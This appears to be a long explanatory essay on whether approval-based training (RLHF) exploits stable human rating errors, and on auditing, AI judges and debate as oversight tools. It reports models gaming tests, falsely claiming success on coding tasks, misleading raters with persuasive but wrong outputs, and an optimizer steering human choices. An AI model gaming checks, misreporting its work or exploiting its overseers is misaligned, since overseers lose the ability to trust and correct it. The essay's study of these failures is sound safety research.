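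The results on stories are also in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the training had cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. They used another AI model to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86 to 88 percent of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. So the system being trained could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward could only reflect how good an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98 percent of questions.

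They then supplied the full stories and used a newer model that could read texts of that length. Accuracy rose from 49 percent before training to 72 percent after. When they brought back the problem of missing information but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. The pattern they call reward hacking, in which the reward goes up while accuracy goes down, did not return. But that definition is demanding, because if approval rises while accuracy stays flat, people are already approving more wrong answers. This is close to what Wen and colleagues originally reported.

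Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the general reward model and used no human evaluators. They also found shortened inputs in the programming task, but in a longer version on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that task. In a reply included in the same post, Wen's group argues that withholding the story from the reward model is realistic, because people with limited time can't check a long text either.

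If the reply is right about how raters work, the original experiment shows what can happen when the judge cannot check an answer. The rerun suggests that a system with the same kind of reward can learn to answer correctly when both it and the judge have the text. For anyone who employs raters, giving them time and access to the source material is therefore at least as important as how the question is worded.

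### Newer evidence on approval

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports higher ratings and worse language after RLHF. More than 80 percent of a model's responses got the top rating, an increase of 48 percent. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the responses contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). Both changes followed RLHF, but that doesn't show that evaluators gave higher ratings because the language had misled them.

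Some errors that survive rewording come from a failure to check rather than from an illusion. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check the references to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and that developers tend to skip this expensive step. A rater who never looks up a made-up reference will accept it in any font, order or phrasing. The error would pass every invariance check, yet anyone who searched for the reference would find the error within a minute.

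Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty online participants picked the better of two AI responses, then explained their choice on the next page. Four times per participant, that page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants detected only 9 percent of these swaps. One person had preferred an explanation that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The swapped response said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

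The experiment shows that many preferences between AI responses are weak, which is almost the opposite of a stable error. It also gives a reason not to treat a rater's explanation as confirmation of the rating. It doesn't mean that 91 percent of ratings are wrong, since a normal rating system would record the first choice.

Wu also trained reward models on preference data after reversing some of the labels at random, then used them to pick the best of up to 64 responses. With half the labels reversed, the data contained no usable information, and the reward model's picks were no better than random. But the scores it gave its picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress. This model also tended to score longer responses higher, so a consistent pattern in a reward model's scores need not come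 from a consistent preference among raters.

### Errors that people build on purpose

Psychologists can design items that make a wrong answer feel right. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) tried to produce false "Aha!" moments, the feelings of sudden discovery that usually accompany a correct solution. Students read ten related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", then solved anagrams. One looked like a scrambled GARDENER but spelled ENDANGER.

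The researchers used a program to generate every possible scramble and measure how closely each one resembled the intended wrong answer. They adjusted the resemblance in informal tests so that people would get stuck for a while before thinking of the wrong word. Among 150 students, these anagrams led to a wrong answer with an "Aha!" moment in 37 percent of trials, compared with 7 to 9 percent for the other anagrams.

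In *The illusion of insight*, Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023) tested 255 people and found that a simple warning did not reduce false insights. A detailed explanation of how the puzzles would deceive people reduced them only slightly.

This supports the idea that suitable outputs exist, but the designers knew the right answers and used them to choose their materials. A quick letter count would also expose the error, because GARDENER has two Rs and ENDANGER has one. In the 2022 experiment, the anagram disappeared from the screen before students typed their solution, so they couldn't compare the two.

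An optimizer can also find such tactics without a person designing them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a neural network to predict how people behave in a simple task. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the simulated behavior, and tested the adversary on real people.

In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw whether their choice had earned a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square but could decide when. It got 157 people to choose its target square 70 percent of the time, mostly by assigning the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose that square. In another task, people had to press a key for common shapes and not press it for a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, but this raised the average number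 of errors over 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7.

The third task was an investment game in which the adversary decided how much of each investment to pay back. When Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded it for its own earnings, it began with generous repayments to win trust and then cut them sharply. When they rewarded it for a fair outcome instead, it made the players' earnings more equal.

The setup resembles RLHF, in which a system is also trained against a model of people and then used with real ones. The adversary got the simulated person to choose the target square 76.4 percent of the time, about six points more than with real people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports a much larger gap for images. Small changes that researchers compute with machine-learning models can also alter how people classify a picture, but they affect machines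 far more.

Someone who has usually seen the target square give a reward is right to prefer it on that evidence. The adversary misled people by selecting what they saw, much as cherry-picked quotations mislead an evaluator, so they weren't under an illusion like "10 cents". Dezfouli and colleagues also rewarded their adversary for steering people, so their experiments show what an optimizer can do when given that goal, not that training on approval does it by accident.

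### Where the remaining mistakes gather

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute apply the worry to AI agents that do alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that even agents with no hidden aims could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment of whether the next system is safe. They did not test this experimentally.

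The argument starts from the claim that much of this research lacks clear criteria of success and that human judgment of it is systematically flawed. Training an AI system on human feedback makes its research look correct to human judges, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Review and retraining can make a larger share of a system's mistakes subtle, even if reviewers never reward a mistake. This happens whenever they remove obvious mistakes at a higher rate than subtle ones. Suppose a system makes 80 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones, and that review and retraining remove 90 percent of the obvious ones but only 20 percent of the subtle ones. That leaves 8 obvious and 16 subtle mistakes. The system now makes fewer of both kinds, but the subtle ones have gone from a fifth of the total to two thirds. The danger is that reviewers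 may miss most of the remaining mistakes and conclude that the system makes almost none.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that optimization could make errors increasingly hard to spot. Training can create new subtle errors, rather than just leave old ones in place, only if reviewers prefer some wrong outputs to the correct ones the system could have produced. The sycophancy results suggest that this sometimes happens with simple factual questions, but they don't show how often it happens with research.

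Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous ether, a medium for light waves that most nineteenth-century physicists believed in without good evidence, as an example of flawed human judgment. Experts shared this error for decades, but later experiments corrected it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects itself this way, but argue that alignment research can't rely on it, because the first clear sign of a mistake might be a dangerous system already in use. The argument is weaker for products such as coding assistants, where many mistakes soon show up as bugs.

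Bowkis and colleagues present mixed evidence from current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. But testers caught these failures, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. They expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify, which is plausible but still a forecast.

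Agents may also make mistakes that human colleagues would not, so reviewers may not look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the purpose of a test to the AI system being tested. Most reviewers would see the problem at once if someone pointed to the file name, but they could easily read past it, as people do with the wrong name in the Moses question.

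Research papers can share errors, as judges do. Ten papers that each suggest a system is safe are much less reassuring if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption.

### Reasons to worry less

AI systems trained on human approval are unlikely to exploit the classic illusions. Psychologists have described them for decades, and anyone can check the answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem by calculation. Developers don't need raters for such problems, because a program can mark the answers. Shapira and colleagues note that when software tests or a proof checker determine the reward, rewarding wrong outputs is a fault in the specification, which developers can look for and repair. This argument is strong for mathematics and much of programming, but not for advice, essays or summaries.

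Real outputs are also long and varied. The wrong answer "10 cents" is tempting only in puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, so a system would gain very little from learning it. A false premise in one sentence of a two-page answer may not affect the rating at all. Training is more likely to reinforce habits that raise ratings across many prompts, such as agreeing with the user, writing at length or appearing to cite sources. Some of these habits exploit weaknesses in human judgment, but an auditor can measure them without knowing which individual answers are wrong.

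Raters also disagree with one another. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs of responses only 56.1 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. If a reward model learns from many such raters, many of their individual errors should cancel out, but shared errors like "10 cents" would remain. How much raters agree probably depends on the task. In the programming study by Wen and colleagues, different evaluators' judgments of the same programs correlated at 0.63.

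Being right is often the easiest way to win approval. Correction earned the higher reward on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, and accuracy rose by 23 points when Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing text. A developer who gives raters the relevant material and enough time to read it can expect training to remove many errors. Errors that raters would still miss under those conditions are a more serious concern.

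### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows an optimizer exploiting an error that persisted when people were shown the same question again. Wen and colleagues showed each question to an evaluator only once, and Shapira and colleagues used reward models to score answers. Grimmer and colleagues found that false insights persist despite warnings, but they built the puzzles themselves. Each step of the argument has some support, but from different experiments with different kinds of error.

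A direct test would use questions whose answers the researchers know but the raters don't. Raters would judge outputs from before and after approval training, with each output presented in several ways and enough time to check it. The researchers would count the wrong outputs that raters approved in every presentation. If that number rose with training, it would be good evidence that optimization can find stable errors. If raters stopped approving the wrong outputs once they had time to read the source, the main problem would be their working conditions, which an employer can change.

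## What can an audit do besides asking again?

An auditor can have raters look for evidence instead of showing them the same output reworded. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirmation Bias* with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each judged GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated which option was right before reading the model's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. They knew when they read the answers that these were usually but not always correct. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

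GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions. Participants ended up right on 74 percent without the list and 73 percent with it. Together they spent about 1,700 hours on research and did no better than someone who had accepted every answer. Their confidence in the model's answers also rose after the research, even for the 12 wrong answers, though by less.

Many participants who found nothing against the model's answer took that as support for it. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding nothing does support an answer, but only to the extent that the search would have revealed an error. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for 20 percent of wrong answers and, through misunderstanding, for 5 percent of right ones. Someone who is 75 percent sure should become 78 percent sure after finding nothing and drop to 43 percent after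 finding a contradiction. For wrong answers, average confidence should therefore fall from 75 to 71 percent. In the experiment it rose, so people probably read too much into finding nothing. With only 12 wrong answers, the evidence online may also have happened to favor some of them.

Recchia and colleagues stress that their results are little evidence about scalable oversight in general, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't judge unaided. They tested only simple aids, on questions with two options, and most participants were not experts. The list of research questions was also mediocre. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of its questions would lead a layperson toward the truth.

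The same article casts doubt on a more encouraging result. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people did best when they didn't talk to the model before answering. They suspect that people answered what they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That strategy can look like good oversight. Suppose a person knows the answer to 40 percent of four-option questions and the model gets 70 percent right. The person alone would score 55 percent by guessing the rest, and the two together would score 82 percent, without anyone catching an error by checking the model's reasoning. The pair's advantage over the model disappears once the model can answer every question the person can.

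An audit could hide the model's answer until the rater has done the research. The experiment didn't test this, and a rater who can guess what the model would say might still be biased.

### Planting known errors

An auditor can also mix in outputs with errors the auditor knows about and count how many the raters miss. This can reveal rater mistakes that no rewording of the question would, because the auditor compares each verdict with an answer key rather than with the rater's other verdicts.

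Suppose raters catch 60 of 100 planted errors and also report 30 real ones. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 50 real errors, and raters missed 20. If real errors are only half as easy to catch, there were about 100, and raters missed 70. After training on approval, the first estimate of missed errors is probably too low, because that training may leave mainly the errors that raters overlook.

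In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) prepared material of this kind in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. For the science questions, they asked experts, most with PhDs, for wrong solutions that could fool a layperson with a calculator and internet access. A language model wrote the first drafts, and the experts revised most of them.

Even experts can't always supply a reliable answer key. In one study, two clinicians gave their own answers to each of 319 medical exam questions, spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Individual clinicians agreed with the official key on only 51 to 59 percent of the questions. On 97 questions neither clinician agreed with the key, and the researchers set those aside as unreliable. The questions were unusually hard because the researchers had mostly chosen ones that GPT-4 got wrong. The clinicians had also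 seen GPT-4's reasoning, which may have misled them. Partway through, the researchers told them that the model did badly on these questions. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69 to 58 percent, and agreement with the key rose from 46 to 58 percent. The other clinicians' agreement hardly changed.

A rater can also reject a flawed output for the wrong reason. In the 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues therefore gave judges separate scores for telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning and for naming the flaw. The first score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when judges reject sound reasoning or accept flawed reasoning.

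| Material | Telling sound from flawed: best AI model, people | Naming the flaw: best AI model, people |
|---|---|---|
| Medical reasoning | 0.94, 0.55 | 80 percent, 34 percent |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97, 0.89 | 77 percent, 60 percent |
| Arguments with the right verdict but a flawed reason | not scored | 40 percent, 26 percent |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94, 0.94 | 82 percent, 85 percent |

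The human scores come from small groups or, for medical reasoning, from one clinician, so they don't show what experts can do at their best. The low scores for arguments that reach the right conclusion are more informative. Both people and models tend to overlook a bad argument when its conclusion is right, and an auditor who checks only the conclusion will overlook it too.

Planted errors can only test for mistakes that someone thought to plant. An item writer who neglects base rates won't plant a case of base-rate neglect, or will mark the wrong answer as correct. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the flaws they used are partly artificial and may differ from those of a deceptive model. Raters who see many planted errors may also become more alert than they are in ordinary work, as people do with Moses-type questions when distortions are common.

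### Calculations and sources

A calculation gives the same result whatever the rater believes. The auditor needs something to check against, such as the two conditions in the bat-and-ball problem, a set of tests for a program, or the document an answer cites.

*FindTheFlaws* includes 325 programs with bugs that GPT-4 missed when asked to look for them. The researchers had already confirmed every bug by running the programs on test cases. They chose these bugs because GPT-4 had missed them, so the number doesn't show how often reading fails, but the cases do show that a test can settle whether a program is wrong when another careful reading may not. Tests fail when they are too easy, as in the study where trained models learned to write wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

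Outside evidence is harder to use when the rater doesn't understand it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that their participants, who could search the internet, often knew too little about the specialized subjects to settle a question in the time they had, even with guidance. Before raters search, an auditor could ask them to write down what they would expect to find if the answer were wrong. A rater who can't do this can't test the answer and should pass it to someone who can.

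### One piece at a time

Judging an output in parts makes each part harder to skip. A false name that is easy to miss in the middle of a paragraph is easier to notice in a sentence shown alone, where there is little else to judge. *FindTheFlaws* describes a 2023 study by Lightman and colleagues that used people's judgments of each step in solutions to competition mathematics. A system trained on these judgments solved 78 percent of the test problems, considerably more than one trained only on whether the final answer was right.

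Mathematics suits this method because each step is usually either valid or not. In surgery, two medical reviewers checked 2,383 sentences from AI-written arguments. At least one objected to 1,077, but the other found nothing wrong with 479 of those. The legal arguments averaged 13 sentences, so even a reviewer who judges each sentence correctly 95 percent of the time would get all 13 right only about half the time.

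Splitting a judgment into parts also misses errors that aren't in any single part. Someone can confirm that a test is 80 percent accurate and that a patient tested positive, but not notice that the base rate is missing. Whoever divides up the judgment decides what raters will look at, so an auditor shouldn't leave this to the system under review. One of Recchia and colleagues' participants worked through GPT-4's research questions one by one, found that everything agreed with its incorrect answer, and became more confident.

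### Doubt as a signal

The experiments on error sensitivity found that people who fall for a lure are often slightly less confident than usual. Without needing an answer key, an auditor could ask raters how sure they are of each rating and recheck the ones they are least sure of.

Rechecking the least confident ratings helps more when confidence is much lower for wrong ratings than for right ones. In one experiment on the Moses illusion, confidence dropped by 0.85 standard deviations among people who later corrected their answer, but by only 0.13 among those who repeated it. Suppose 30 of 100 ratings are wrong, confidence follows a bell curve, and an auditor can recheck 20. Choosing 20 at random would catch 6 wrong ratings on average. Choosing the 20 least confident would catch about 11 if the difference were 0.85, but only about 7 if it were 0.13. Low confidence may therefore mostly point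 to errors that people would correct if asked again.

The experiments also compared each tempting problem with a matched one that had no lure, but an auditor has no such match for an ordinary output. Comparing each rater's confidence with their usual level would at least keep cautious raters from filling the whole list. If the audit approves only confident ratings, training may also favor outputs that make people confident, whether or not the outputs are correct.

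*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* suggests using mistaken ratings instead of discarding them, by modeling what an evaluator believes about the AI system's behavior and interpreting the feedback in that light. If developers know that a rater wrongly thinks a program saved a file, they can treat the rater's approval as approval of saving files, not of what the program did. But they have to know or infer the mistaken belief, and several beliefs could explain the same feedback.

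### Do AI judges fall for the same lures?

Many developers already use language models as judges because they are cheap and not subject to boredom. An AI judge can detect a rater's stable error only if it doesn't make the same error.

Advanced language models usually avoid the human errors on the classic puzzles. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) tested models on variants of the Cognitive Reflection Test and on Moses-type questions, such as where whales have their gills. Some models made human-like errors, but GPT-4 did not. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), advanced models also beat people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, although some still showed belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable.

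Models may do well on famous puzzles because they have seen the answers. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight recent models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models averaged 96 percent on 50 textbook probability problems but 59 percent on 20 problems designed to mislead intuition, where the best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, reached 84 percent. On classic paradoxes, disguising the story lowered performance by more than 20 percent on average.

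One disguised problem was a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, which hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep that the contestant wants to win. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another door with a sheep behind it, and the sheep is the ordinary one. The contestant should switch doors in the famous version but should stay in this one, because the first door hides the valuable sheep two times out of three. Several models said to switch. They had learned the correct answer to the famous version, and it lured them into the wrong answer here.

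A wrong suggestion in the prompt also lowered accuracy. A wrong answer alone reduced it by 11 percent, and a wrong answer with another model's explanation reduced it by 34 percent. This matters for model judges, since they usually read another model's explanation. The test had only twenty problems, though, and newer models may do better.

An auditor who can read a model's reasoning could look there for signs of doubt about a false premise. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into questions, some neutral and some that took the claim for granted. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false claims. When the user demanded a report with evidence for the claim, they failed on 37 to 70 percent. The researchers didn't check whether each model had the relevant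 knowledge, so some failures may reflect ignorance rather than a counterpart of the Moses illusion. In 57 percent of the 240 failures they read closely, the model's reasoning included expressions of uncertainty.

A judge can also reason correctly and still penalize others for doing the same. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether a man or a woman who had performed surgery was more likely to be the doctor rather than the nurse. The models combined base rates with evidence about as well as people do, but they condemned a hypothetical person who reasoned the same way, and more strongly than people did. Both models are now old, and asking about someone's competence and morality is different from asking whether their answer is right. Still, a judge like this could give a low rating to a correct use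 of a base rate.

Other weaknesses are closer to those of ordinary raters. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), earlier research found that fake references and rich formatting sway both AI and human judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that judges trained on human ratings inevitably inherit the raters' biases. This is most likely for errors that most raters share. Reasoning before the verdict helps somewhat. When researchers padded the worse answer in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), reasoning raised a small model's consistency score from 74 to 83.

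### Ten judges worth three and a half

Several AI judges may fail to correct one another because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. More accurate models were more likely to share the same wrong answer. When one of these models judges another, it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have chosen that answer itself.

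Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Bowkis and colleagues point to a likely cause: AI systems may share weights, data and training methods.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much a panel is worth. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

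n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The researchers' main panel of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.206, so it was worth about 3.5 independent judges. They also compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from five small models | 63 percent | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60 percent |
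| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92 percent | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93 percent |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89 percent | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90 percent |
| Those six and five small models | 78 percent | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92 percent |

The three leading models come from different companies, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. They were still the most accurate panel, so greater independence isn't always worth a loss of accuracy. An auditor should treat their agreement as little more than one good opinion.

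Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes the judges share. An auditor of human ratings also needs to know how often AI judges make the same mistakes as the raters. These panel studies didn't measure that for lures.

### A debate that allows for mistakes

AI systems can also help people judge without replacing them. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about a claim and a person decides who is right. Irving describes debate as a shortcut through a huge calculation, in which people could in principle break a hard question into many small ones and answer them all. Debaters can go straight to the small questions that matter. If people are systematically wrong about the small questions, the full calculation can give a wrong answer, and a perfect debate will only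 reach the same answer faster.

Irving thinks better rules could protect debate from some systematic errors. One set of rules relies on an assumption about how many mistakes people make, without requiring anyone to know where they are.

1. Assume that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly. The fraction depends on how often each question comes up, which a probability distribution μ describes.
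2. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true. The other, Bob, tries to defeat her argument.
3. Bob marks a set of questions. A question drawn at random from μ may fall into this set with probability at most ε.
4. Whenever the debate depends on a person's answer to a marked question, Bob may replace it with any answer he likes.
5. Alice wins only if her argument still works.

The rules protect against mistakes because Bob can mark exactly the questions that people get wrong and fill in the correct answers. If Alice's argument works for every set that Bob could mark, it works for this set, so it would also have worked if people had made no mistakes.

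Suppose there are 100 equally common questions and ε is 2 percent, so Bob can overwrite two answers. Alice claims that a program is safe to run and gives three arguments, each enough on its own and each resting on a person's answer to a different question. Bob can defeat only two of them, so Alice wins. With only two such arguments, she would lose. She would also lose with one argument that needed all three answers, because Bob would only have to change one. If the claim is false, any sufficient argument for it must rest on a wrong answer. If people gave at most two wrong answers, Bob can correct them all and win.

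Some true claims have no backup argument and will lose under this protection. The guarantee also assumes debaters of unlimited ability, and it is less clear what happens with real ones. Bob can't list every question he wants to mark, so a frozen copy of him could decide whether to mark each one as it comes up. The copy could be tested on random questions from μ to check that it doesn't mark too many.

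### Ordinary questions and debaters' questions

Choosing μ is the harder problem. It could describe the questions people normally face or the ones trained debaters put to them, and the error rates for the two may be completely different.

If people get 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions wrong, their error rate is 1 percent. If debaters then learn which questions help them win and ask only 50, including 40 of those 100, people will be wrong 80 percent of the time, although their judgment hasn't changed. Psychologists made a similar selection when they picked the bat-and-ball problem.

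If the rules measure ε on ordinary questions, Bob's allowance may be far too generous. The questions that matter for one unusual program are such a tiny share of all questions that Bob could mark every one, and then Alice could hardly ever prove anything about that program. Measuring ε on the debaters' own questions makes the allowance more sensible, and researchers can identify those questions by watching the debates. But a low error rate on ordinary questions would then no longer justify the assumption, and further training may change the debaters' questions again.

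One reader of the proposal asked how anyone could measure ε when the correct answers to many questions are unknown. An audit could spend much more on a sample of questions, giving teams of experts plenty of time, and compare their answers with the usual ones. This works only if the experts don't share the error. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* had about half an hour per question and often still disagreed with the official key, so it wasn't clear who was wrong.

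Another reply is to raise ε until debates stop producing useful results, then lower it slightly. This finds the largest error rate the method can allow for and still be useful, but people's actual error rate on the debaters' questions could be higher.
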